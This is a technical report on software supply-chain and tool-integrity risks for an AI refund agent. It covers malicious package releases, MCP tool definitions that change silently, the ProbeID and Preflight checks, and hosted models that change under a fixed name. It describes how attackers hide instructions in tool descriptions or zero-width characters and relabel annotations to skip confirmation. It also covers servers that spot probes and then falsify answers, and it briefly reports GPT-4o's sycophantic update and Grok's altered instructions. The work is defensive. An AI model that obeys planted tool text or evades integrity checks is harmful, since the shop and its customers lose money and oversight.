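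The TanStack releases stand out because they passed a provenance check. The Hacker News quotes researchers at StepSecurity, a supply-chain security company, who found valid attestations on them at SLSA Build Level 3, the highest level of the *Build* track described earlier. The attestations were accurate because the project's own release workflow had published the packages. A verifier that checked the signature, the build platform and the repository would have passed them. The same campaign also reached `mistralai` and `guardrails-ai`, two Python packages that AI developers use, and `@squawk/mcp`, whose name suggests a tool server.

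LiteLLM had a second incident on 21 October, although the company had strengthened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images and short-lived publishing credentials among the improvements. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges in its incident reports that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0, so a check for a valid signature would have accepted it.

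Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the container image's build records gave its source as `Berri-AI/litellm`, whereas the real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`. A person reading the records could easily have missed the extra hyphen, but a stricter check that compared the source repository with an exact expected name, as SLSA's guidance recommends, should have rejected the image.

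On 17 November, an attacker uploaded malicious versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, to PyPI. Help Net Security reports that the second upload came after PyPI had quarantined the first. An operator who responded to the first warning by blocking only 1.26.1 could therefore have received 1.26.2. Pinning 1.26.0, the last clean release, would have been safer. Both malicious versions still used Microsoft's genuine core package and the framework worked as usual, so tests of the agent's normal functions would have passed.

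| Check | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October | agent-framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install from a lockfile made before the attack | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| Verify a signature or attestation | Probably had none to verify | Passes | Passes | Unclear |
| Compare the package with the project's public source | Finds extra code | Probably finds extra code | Finds extra code | Probably finds extra code |

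The table has no row for enforced digests because they would have added no protection in these cases, where the attackers published new versions and didn't change the files of old ones. One entry is "unclear" because none of the security companies' reports explains how the attacker gained the right to publish.

Comparing a package with its source is the best of the checks that can examine a new release. After the March attack, LiteLLM did this for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. It downloaded each published file, computed its digest, scanned it for known signs of the attack and compared its contents with the matching commit in the public repository. The comparison works well for Python code, which packages mostly contain in readable form. Compiled files are harder to compare because the verifier has to repeat the build and get the same bytes. The comparison also can't find malicious code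 that an attacker has put into the public source.

Several of these releases ran their malicious code whenever Python started, even if the program never used the package. Running `pip list` starts Python, so in a suspect environment it may also start the malware. An operator can avoid this by reading the installed files from outside, for instance by copying the container's filesystem to a clean machine and comparing the package files' digests with those in the original archives. Reinstalling a clean release removes the malicious code, but stolen credentials keep working until somebody revokes them.

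### How likely is a bad install?

Suppose the refund agent's tool server installs its packages afresh 20 times a day, at times spread evenly over the day and night. A malicious release then appears and stays available for 39 minutes, about as long as the March releases by LiteLLM's own account. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the expected number of bad installs is

20 × 39 / 1,440 ≈ 0.54.

If the installs are independent, the chance of at least one bad install is about 42%. This figure depends heavily on how long the release stays up.

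| Incident | Minutes available | Expected bad installs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM in March, by LiteLLM's account | 40 | 0.56 | 43% |
| LiteLLM in October, on PyPI | 104 | 1.4 | 78% |
| LiteLLM in March, by NHS Digital's account | 179 | 2.5 | 93% |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that every copy started during the window installs the bad release, as an unpinned install of the newest version normally does, and that the installs are spread out. If all 20 copies start together every morning, the expected number of bad installs is still 0.54 for an attack at a random time of day, but there is about a 3% chance that the shop gets 20 bad installs and a 97% chance that it gets none.

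Installing packages only when building the image gives the shop fewer chances to pick up malware, but a longer exposure window if it does. With one build a day, the expected number of bad builds is 39 / 1,440, or about 0.03. Every copy of the agent started from a bad image will contain the malware, including copies started long after PyPI has removed the release.

### Waiting before adopting a release

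A waiting period removes most of this risk for little effort. The resolver ignores any release younger than a set age, so the newest release it can choose has been public for at least that long. The Python tool uv has a setting for this called `exclude-newer`, and the JavaScript tool pnpm has one called `minimumReleaseAge`. If a bad release stays available for *T* minutes and the shop waits *W* minutes, the expected number of bad installs becomes

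installs per day × max(0, *T* − *W*) / 1,440.

When *W* is longer than *T*, this is zero. Waiting one day would have been enough for every window in the table. The one-week delay that Datadog suggests allows time to discover malware that goes unnoticed for days.

The zero depends on somebody finding the malware while the shop waits. This can happen even if every shop waits, because researchers examine new packages without needing ordinary users to install them first. Three security companies caught the malicious agent-framework releases, for example. Waiting will not help against malicious code that stays hidden for longer than the waiting period. The wait must also apply to transitive dependencies and tool servers, not just the framework.

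Waiting to update delays security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a verified release. In a later security advisory, LiteLLM (2026) describes a flaw in how its proxy, a server that passes requests to model providers, checks API keys. The flaw affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6. Users who followed the March advice avoided the malware, but those who ran the proxy and stayed on 1.82.6 still had a serious vulnerability.

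Waiting to install a fix may be riskiest just after it comes out. LiteLLM argues that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to build an exploit before users have upgraded. It plans to give organisations fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry before publishing them. LiteLLM has a commercial interest in that product, but the worry is reasonable because a public fix shows attackers where the flaw is.

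A fixed waiting period can also select a release already known to be faulty, because package indexes usually remove malware but tend to leave ordinary bad releases available. LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke the reuse of cached prompts for some customers, whose spending rose two- to threefold while the answers stayed correct. LiteLLM dates the problem from 4 July and released the fix, 1.91.2, on 10 July. If 1.91.0 came out on 4 July, a resolver with a seven-day wait could have installed it on 11 July, when the fix was one day old and still too recent to install.

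The shop should therefore be able to override the wait for a particular release, after somebody has read the advisory and compared the new package with its source. Otherwise, a waiting period combined with automatic update proposals will usually delay updates less than a forgotten pin. If package pins last about as long as hand-edited base tags in official images, which have a median of 74 days, the delay would be far longer than a week.

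### Testing what a new release does

Version numbers and digests identify a release but do not show what it does. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs a Python package in a sandbox before the application may use it, and compares the package's behaviour with that of an earlier version.

Preflight reads the application's source code to find which functions it uses from each package. It takes the exact versions from the lockfile and rejects any dependency without an exact version. A language model then writes a short test program, called a harness, that calls those functions, and a conventional program checks that the harness is valid. Preflight installs the package and runs the harness inside a restricted container. It records network connections, reads of sensitive settings, file writes and the programs the package starts. This record is called a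 behavioural fingerprint.

Many harmless packages open network connections or write files, so Preflight looks mainly for new behaviour. For an application *A*, a new version *P*ᵥ and an earlier version *P*ᵦ, it computes

Δ = F(*P*ᵥ, *A*) \ F(*P*ᵦ, *A*),

where F is the set of behaviours in the fingerprint and the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". For the refund agent, a network address that version 2.5 of the framework contacts and version 2.4 did not would be in Δ. Two or more critical findings make the verdict malicious, one makes it suspicious, and none makes it clean, unless a scan of the package's code finds something critical.

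Preflight records the verdict in a signed attestation, along with digests of the application and its lockfile. A separate checker lets the application run only if the verdict is clean and the digests still match. Any edit to the lockfile therefore invalidates the old verdict, and the application must be tested again before it can run.

Jandali and colleagues tested Preflight on four real incidents, using two different applications for LiteLLM.

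| Package and application | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, ordinary client | 1.82.6 with 1.82.7 | Clean |
| LiteLLM, proxy server | 1.82.6 with 1.82.7 | Malicious |
| Ultralytics, an image-recognition library | 8.3.40 with 8.3.41 | Malicious |
| ctx, a small utility package | 0.1.2 with 0.2.2 | Malicious |
| DurableTask | No earlier version to compare | Malicious |

The clean verdict is correct only in the sense that the client application did not run the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7, which was in the proxy server. The malware was still on the machine, and anyone who started the proxy from that installation would have run it, so an operator should still keep 1.82.7 out of the image. Version 1.82.8, which Jandali and colleagues did not test, also contained a file that ran whenever Python started, so it would have been dangerous to the client as well.

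The DurableTask verdict is weaker than it looks because two of the three network endpoints it rests on belonged to the sandbox. Without those two, Preflight's rule would have rated the package "suspicious". Preflight could have counted the same two endpoints against a harmless package, because it had no earlier version to compare with and so couldn't filter out the sandbox's own traffic.

Preflight classified Ultralytics and ctx as clean when it only imported the packages, but as malicious when it called the functions that the application used. Jandali and colleagues don't claim that this step needs a language model, because they didn't compare the model's harnesses with harnesses written by a fixed procedure that had the same information.

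Preflight also flagged none of 100 benign packages related to AI and data work. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a team that reviews several hundred package updates a month might see several false alarms, which is probably tolerable if each takes a few minutes to dismiss. Four incidents are too few to estimate how much malware Preflight would miss. Attackers could also evade it with code that waits for a certain date or input, or that stays inactive when it detects a sandbox.

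### Checking code as the program loads it

SBOM.EXE, a research tool for Java, checks code later, while the program is running. It first builds a list of permitted classes (the units in which Java loads code) from the application and its dependencies, with a digest of each class. Whenever the running program tries to load a class, SBOM.EXE blocks it if it is not on the list or has been altered.

If an agent written in Java downloaded a library during a task, SBOM.EXE would stop the program from loading the library's classes because they would not be on the list. Preflight and the lockfile both miss this case. However, SBOM.EXE doesn't check whether a permitted class is safe. If the shop had approved a malicious release, its classes would be on the list with correct digests, and the program could load them.

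Most agent frameworks use Python, where a similar list would be harder to enforce. It would have to cover the files that run when Python starts, the modules the program imports later, and compiled extensions. Python programs can also build code as text and run it. Some agents do this by design, for example by having the model write a short script to analyse a spreadsheet. An operator cannot record a digest for a script before the model writes it, so they would have to forbid this feature or run such scripts in a separate sandbox without the agent's credentials.

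## Tools and prompts that change without a new version

The refund agent's two tool servers run outside its container, so neither the image digest nor the lockfile covers them. Their tool definitions and code can change while every version number in the shop's records stays the same.

### How a tool definition reaches the model

Under MCP, the agent gets and uses tool definitions roughly like this:

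1. The agent's MCP client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns its tool definitions. Besides the name, description and input schema, a definition can contain an output schema and annotations, which are hints such as "this tool only reads data".
3. The client puts the definitions into the model's context, along with the prompt and the customer's message.
4. The model chooses a tool and writes the arguments for the call.
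5. The client sends the call to the server and puts the response into the model's context.

The model often has little information about a tool beyond its description. Suppose the payment tool's description reads "Pays a refund to the customer's card. For amounts over €200, get a supervisor's approval first." If somebody at the payment company deletes the second sentence to tidy up the text, the model may start paying large refunds without approval. Yang and colleagues cite benchmarks from 2024 in which minor changes to descriptions made strong models noticeably worse at choosing tools. The effect may be smaller in newer models.

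A harmful edit can also be hard to see. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), attackers can hide instructions in zero-width characters, which a human reviewer won't notice, or in the descriptions of individual input fields. Annotations can matter even if the model ignores them. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), a client might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only but ask for confirmation if the server marks it as destructive. Changing the mark from destructive to read-only could therefore remove the confirmation step. The protocol's draft specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from trusted servers, but the shop already trusts this server.

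The client gets new definitions the next time it fetches the list. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol requires servers to state how long a client may treat a list as fresh (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). McCaffrey (2026) explains in *TTL for List Results* that this period is only an estimate. A server may change its list sooner, and if it supports change notices it should send one, but it doesn't have to. With a five-minute setting, the refund agent could use the old payment description for up to five minutes and then pick up the new one without anyone at the shop doing anything.

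The same revision removed sessions, so any request can go to any copy of the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). While the payment company rolls out an update, the agent could therefore get its tool definitions from the old version and send its call to the new one.

### Prompts and skills

MCP servers can also supply prompt templates. A client gets the list of prompts under the same caching rules as the list of tools, but fetches each prompt's text in a separate request. An operator who hashes only the list won't notice a change in the text.

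The refund agent reads its own template only when it starts. If somebody edits the template on Wednesday, copies that started on Monday keep using the old text, while a copy that starts on Friday uses the new text. The shop can record a digest of the approved template and have each copy check the template it reads at startup against that digest. The digest should be computed before the agent fills in names and order numbers, since the finished prompt differs for every customer.

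A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. ClawHub's *MCP Best Practices*, for example, begins with a long list of situations in which the agent should use the skill, and this list influences the model much as a tool description does. The install command gives the skill's name but no version. The name is a mutable reference, so two installations could get different instructions. The shop can handle skills more easily than remote tools because it has the files. It can copy an approved skill into the image and hash all the skill's files, including scripts, but the hashes won't cover anything the scripts download later.

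### What a hash of the definition detects

*MCPThreatHive* notes that MCP has no version pinning or content addressing for tool descriptions, so a client can't request a definition by its digest. The list of July changes to MCP includes neither feature, so for now the shop has to compute the digests itself. *ETDI* (2025) proposed adding OAuth, a standard for granting access, to tool definitions because clients had no built-in way to verify who had made a tool.

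The client can compute a digest of each tool definition by writing it in a fixed format, with the fields in sorted order, and hashing the result. Whenever the client fetches the tool list, it computes the digests again and withholds any tool whose definition has changed. The client should hash the same copy that it gives the model, because a separate fetch might return something else.

Hashing each tool separately works better than hashing the whole list. Under the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), the set of tools may depend on the caller's credentials, and a stable order is recommended but not required. Long lists arrive in pages, and McCaffrey warns that these may be inconsistent with each other if the list changes between requests.

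*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems published in March, states that clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. At least one toolkit, Vercel's AI SDK, can now flag such changes. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an SDK function that computes a digest of each tool's description, input schema and title and reports any differences. The digest doesn't include annotations, so the shop would have to add them.

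*MCP-38* distinguishes several ways in which a server can change after an audit, and a definition hash detects only some of them.

| Change after approval | Does the definition's digest change? |
|---|---|
| Somebody rewrites the description | Yes |
| Somebody alters the server's code behind the same interface | No |
| The server picks up a malicious dependency | No |
| Requests go to a different endpoint | Not if that endpoint sends the same definitions |
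| Many small changes add up | Yes for edits to the text, no for changes to the code |

The digest covers only the tool's definition, not the code behind it. Chen and colleagues tested this with sets of five tools that shared one definition, where only one tool behaved as described. Choosing by definition hash found the right tool 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

### A mail tool altered after adoption

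In September 2025, someone published an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` on npm, which let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, reports that the publisher had copied the code of Postmark's genuine server and that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher.

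Postmark and Koi Security both describe an attacker who built trust over 15 versions. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the malicious version appeared on 17 September, only two days after the package first appeared. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* gives Koi Security's figure of 1,500 downloads a week, but this isn't a count of victims because one team's automated builds can download a package many times.

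The version number changed in this case, so a lockfile would have kept out 1.0.16. A team that started the server by name alone could have received it at the next start. If the publisher had run the server as a remote service instead, its users would have had no version to pin. A definition hash would probably not have helped, because adding a blind copy doesn't require changing the tool's description.

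### Checking a tool by its responses

ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, compares what a tool returns now with what it returned at approval. They designed it mainly for registries where several tools have identical descriptions and the agent must find the one it approved. It also works for a single server that may have changed while keeping its trusted name, as with the shop's order lookup tool.

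1. At approval, ProbeID uses the tool's input schema to generate valid test inputs, called probes. It sends them to the trusted tool and stores the responses as the reference.
2. At a later check, it secretly picks some of the stored probes at random and sends them to the server.
3. It removes fields that are expected to vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the remaining fields in a standard order.
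4. It computes a distance between 0 and 1 for each pair of old and new responses, and averages these distances.
5. It accepts the tool if the average is below a threshold. With several candidates, the closest one must also be clearly closer than the runner-up.
6. Otherwise it abstains, and the agent can refuse the call or refer the decision to a person.

For a single value, the distance is 0 if the old and new values match and 1 if they don't. For a response with several fields, it is the average over the fields, with a missing field counting as 1. If the order lookup returns four fields and only the amount has changed, the distance is 1/4, or 0.25. ProbeID computes separate distances for the output, the status code and any observed change in the server's state, and combines them as

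*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)(1 − *d*₃).

A difference in the output therefore keeps its full weight even if the status and state are unchanged.

The threshold for a single server is *s* + ε. The first term, *s*, is the distance between two sets of responses from the genuine tool, which is zero if the tool always answers the same way. The second, ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2*m*)), allows for chance, where *m* is the number of probes and δ is the acceptable probability of error. With δ = 0.05, ε is 0.06 for 512 probes but 0.51 for seven, so a server could get three of the seven completely wrong and still pass.

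Removing varying fields in step 3 can hide real changes. ProbeID's standard list of fields to drop includes `id` and `date`. If the order lookup returned the purchase date in a field called `date`, a server could falsify every date without affecting the distance, and the agent might refund orders long after the return period had ended. The shop should therefore write its own list. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the standard list made 40 altered tools look identical to genuine ones, mostly because the alteration had deleted a date, `id` or cursor field.

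The probes have to be secret because a malicious server that knew them could answer those inputs correctly and falsify the rest. If the server doesn't know them and answers 90% of inputs correctly, the chance that *m* random probes all miss the falsified answers is 0.9 to the power *m*, which is about 19% for 16 probes and 0.6% for 48. But when Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID in an agent, every check used the full set of probes, so a server that kept logs could have learned them. Their guarantee doesn't cover such an attacker.

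### How many probes are enough

For a choice among several candidates, Chen and colleagues prove that the closest one is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

*m* > (2/γ²) ln(2(*n* + *k*)/δ).

In this formula:

- *m* is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- *n* is the number of tools in the original registry and *k* the number of imitations added later, so there are at most *n* + *k* candidates.
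- γ is the margin. It measures how much further from the reference the closest wrong candidate is than the genuine tool, on average over all possible probes.
- δ is the acceptable probability of choosing wrongly.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and there are nine candidates, then 2/γ² = 8 and ln(2 × 9/0.05) = ln 360 ≈ 5.89. Their product is about 47.1, so 48 probes are enough. All nine candidates must answer each probe, so the check takes 432 calls.

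By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of *m* independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2*m*ε²). The closest candidate can be the wrong one only if some candidate's average is off by at least γ/2. The formula follows from setting ε = γ/2, summing this bound over all *n* + *k* candidates and requiring the total to be at most δ.

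| Margin γ | Candidates | Probes per candidate, for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 53 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 189 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1,178 |

Extra imitations require few additional probes, but subtle changes take many probes to detect. The operator can't know γ in advance because it depends on what the attacker changes. If no probe reaches the change, γ is zero and no number of probes will detect the change.

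The bound also requires independent random probes and a genuine tool among the candidates, and it applies to a rule that always picks the closest candidate. ProbeID's actual rule may abstain, and it needs 189 probes to guarantee that it returns the genuine tool at γ = 0.5 with the same nine candidates and δ. The shop needs fewer probes because it only has to decide whether to accept one server. Chen and colleagues' result for a single candidate implies that 30 probes are enough to refuse a replacement at that margin with 95% probability.

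### Eleven weeks of real servers

Chen and colleagues also measured how often real tools change. They chose 18 servers from public registries based on publisher reputation, download count and whether the servers offered read-only access without an API key, and pinned each one to an exact version. Two wouldn't start without keys, which left 16 servers with 59 tools.

One study of 59 tools sent every probe three times on the first day to learn how much each tool's responses normally vary. It then repeated the probes eleven times over eleven weeks and counted a tool as changed only if its responses varied more than that. Seven tools changed, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same.

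| Tools | What happened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Readings and forecasts changed | Legitimate updates |
| A tool that recommends AWS documentation | Its distance rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days | Probably a change in the service it queries, cause unknown |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | Error messages changed form after a reinstall | An unpinned validation library |

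The reinstall changed responses because the servers' shared toolkit accepted a range of versions of that library, as in the earlier example of dependencies that change while the release stays fixed. Chen and colleagues hadn't recorded which version of the library was installed before, so they claim only that the same server versions gave different responses after being reinstalled. They found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases.

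Seven out of 59 is about 12%, but that is not a reliable estimate for tool servers in general. The sample is small and favours reputable publishers, and weather tools are supposed to change. Ten of the tools that never varied on the first day had also answered every probe with an error, so their apparent stability is uninformative.

ProbeID's decision rule would have missed some of these changes. Chen and colleagues applied a version with at most 32 probes to the last set of responses, and it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had just one recorded probe, too few for the threshold to exclude anything.

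### ProbeID in a working agent

To test whether the method protects an agent, Chen and colleagues ran 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use MCP servers. The tasks used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced the genuine servers with altered ones with identical definitions. They then repeated each call on the genuine server, which showed them every wrong value the agent had received.

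| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values among the calls they could check | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

With the genuine servers, ProbeID made 269 checks and refused no calls. The number of affected tasks in each condition was the same in two further runs. However, 16 tasks is a small sample, and a task without a wrong value may still have failed if ProbeID refused a call it needed.

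The benchmark scored every task as a success, with or without the altered servers, so an operator who monitored only task completion would have missed all 93 wrong values.

The 20 wrong values that got past ProbeID came from two tools whose alterations no probe triggered. One tool calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has already stored under a name. ProbeID's probes used names that matched no stored matrix, so the genuine and altered servers both replied that they couldn't find it. The other tool converts batches of units. Its schema is complicated, and ProbeID could generate only seven distinct probes from it, none of which used a type of conversion that the altered server got wrong. Both altered tools had a distance of exactly zero.

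The shop could have the same problem with its order lookup, because most randomly generated order numbers would return "not found". Creating some test orders and writing the probes by hand would work better.

### Exact comparison

A simpler method counts the probes whose response, after step 3, differs from the reference in any way. In the agent test, this exact comparison needed 32 probes per check. The agent received 22 wrong values across 8 tasks, and the checks took 8,412 probe calls instead of 126,428. These are single runs, so they show that exact comparison can give similar protection with far fewer probe calls, but not that it protects better.

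When an altered converter gets one field wrong in a response with several fields, ProbeID's distance for that response is small, while exact comparison counts the whole response as different. Exact comparison therefore made the margin four to five times larger for most of the altered tools. Under the bound, the required number of probes falls with the square of the margin, so it drops by a factor of roughly 16 to 25 for those tools.

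Exact comparison has trouble when responses naturally vary. Chen and colleagues measured how often each method found the genuine tool among five candidates.

| Responses | ProbeID's distance | Exact comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No random variation | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Ten varying fields that step 3 doesn't remove | 95.0% | 8.3% |
| Each value altered at random with 20% probability | 92.7% | 64.1% |

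The tie in the top row means little, because even a rule that looked only at the type and length of each response scored 92.7%. In the bottom row, a statistical test that compares whole sets of responses scored highest, at 94.9%. A shop whose order lookup always gives the same answer for a test order could start with exact comparison and switch methods only if harmless variation causes false alarms.

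Making either method more sensitive has a drawback. In a separate study of 38 tools, Chen and colleagues altered the responses to about one input in twenty. Even with 512 probes, ProbeID accepted the altered version of 14 of the 22 tools that ran locally and had enough distinct inputs. A stricter threshold, which they added after seeing these results, caught every harmful alteration that the probes reached. When applied to ProbeID's distance, it also rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer, so an operator would have to inspect each of those updates and record a new reference.

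### Side effects and bad references

Comparing responses would probably not have detected the attack through `postmark-mcp`. An agent that sent an email would still have received the usual confirmation, while the server sent a copy to somebody else. ProbeID can observe what a server returns and, in a test environment, some changes to its state, but not where else the server sends data. The shop can look for the copies in its email logs or restrict the server's network connections if it runs the server itself, but not if another company does.

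The reference also has to come from a clean tool. If the payment company's server was already compromised when the shop recorded its responses, ProbeID will treat the compromised behaviour as correct. If the company later repairs the server, ProbeID may refuse it.

A malicious server could also detect a check, answer it correctly, and then go back to falsifying its answers to ordinary requests. The altered servers in these experiments didn't distinguish probes from ordinary requests, but a burst of several dozen unusual inputs would be easy to detect.

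The shop would most like to check the refund agent's payment tool, but this tool is also the hardest to probe because every successful probe pays out money. Chen and colleagues recommend probing such tools in a sandbox that starts from the same state each time. In their tests, this worked for a counter and a small data store, both of which they ran themselves. The shop would need the payment company to provide a test mode, and even if a check succeeded there, the live service might handle real refunds differently.

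## How a hosted model can change under the same name

A tool server sends definitions that the shop can hash, but the model provider sends only replies. The refund agent sends its requests to `support-model-latest`, and software at other companies determines which model answers.

### From the model name to the reply

Suppose the shop sends its requests through a gateway such as LiteLLM's proxy, which offers one address for several model providers. A request then goes through roughly these steps:

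1. The gateway looks up the model name in its configuration and forwards the request to a provider. If that provider is down, some gateways switch to another provider or model.
2. The provider resolves the name. An alias leads to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. A *snapshot* name, which often includes a date, leads to one saved version of the weights.
3. A router picks one of many groups of servers, for example by the length of the request.
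4. The provider may add a hidden system prompt, which contains instructions the customer doesn't see. Safety classifiers may block the request or the reply.
5. The server runs the weights at a certain numerical precision. A provider can quantize the weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but changes some of its answers.
6. Inference software computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), picks a token and repeats. The hardware and the compiler can affect the result, because chips differ in how they round and add numbers.

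| Part | Can the shop fix it? | Can the shop see what it got? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Yes, if the shop runs it | Yes, from its logs |
| Alias or snapshot | Yes, by requesting a snapshot | Only the name the provider reports |
| Settings such as temperature | Yes, by sending them with each request | Yes |
| Router | At most the region | No |
| Hidden prompt and classifiers | No | Only if the provider publishes them |
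| Weights | No | No |
| Precision, inference software and hardware | No | Rarely |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that it won't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. But some names are aliases that move between snapshots, and an operator can't identify them by their form. `claude-sonnet-4-6` names one fixed snapshot even though it has no date, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that such aliases typically moved within a week of a new release.

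The promise does not cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic (the code that picks tokens). Anthropic says these can change, and that the changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias points to the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new targets for it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, and recommends other models for production. An alias with a version number can also change which model it points to. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 3 March and pointed it at a newer model 13 days later.

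| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Names that move | Dateless aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | Aliases such as `chat-latest` |
| Names for one snapshot | Dated IDs, and dateless IDs from 4.6 on | Dated names such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` |
| What can still change under a fixed name | Router, classifiers and sampling | Inference software, for example |
| Retirement | A separate schedule for each ID | Usually at least six months' notice, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews |

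The notice periods come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which allows shorter ones for safety or legal compliance. Even dated snapshots are eventually retired. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 11 December, 16 months after the date in its name. Requests to a retired model fail, so the shop would notice the change unless its gateway automatically switches to another model.

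A gateway can also undo a pin by translating model names. One snapshot of Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's own service and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud. If somebody configures the gateway to translate either name to the alias without a date, the shop loses its pin without any change to the agent.

### Deliberate changes

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with ChatGPT users. OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed the update within four days (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). The label "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had.

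Smaller updates can reach customers who use the API, the interface that other software uses to call a model. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI fixed GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the model can process. It told customers that some results might improve and that they didn't need to do anything. If the refund agent had used GPT-5.4 to judge photos of damaged goods, some of its decisions could have changed that day. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its inference software, and said the weights were unchanged.

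A provider can also change the software between the model and the user. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in early 2026 to its coding tool Claude Code, its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and its Cowork product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
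- On 26 March, it released a feature that should have cleared the model's earlier reasoning once after a long pause. Because of a bug, the feature cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

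The API was unaffected, so a refund agent that called it directly would have behaved as before, but one built on the Agent SDK might not have. Anthropic shipped the fix for the second problem in a numbered version of Claude Code, so a customer can pin at least part of this layer to a specific version.

### Faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September, and attributes them entirely to infrastructure.

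On 5 August, the router began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August greatly increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. After one misrouted request, a user's next requests were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had persistent trouble while others had none.

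The misrouting rate also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and staying below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Customers on different platforms had received replies of different quality, although in October 2025 Anthropic's documentation described snapshots with the same date as identical across all platforms. That description may well have been true of the weights throughout.

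On 25 August, Anthropic introduced the other two faults. One was a misconfiguration of its TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a question in English could get a reply with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle.

The other came from new code for choosing tokens. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable ones. A compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed it, believing it had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The repair also changed behaviour. Anthropic switched to an exact method and warned that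 the choice among less likely tokens might differ slightly.

Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic ran the servers and still took weeks to find the causes, so a customer who sees only the replies has little chance of finding them. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, and each was routed independently, a test of 50 requests would have missed the problem about two times in three.

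### Altered instructions at xAI

In 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, behaved strangely on the social network X three times after changes to its instructions.

The first case, which became public in February, was an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change after users reported it (The Decoder, 2025, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*).

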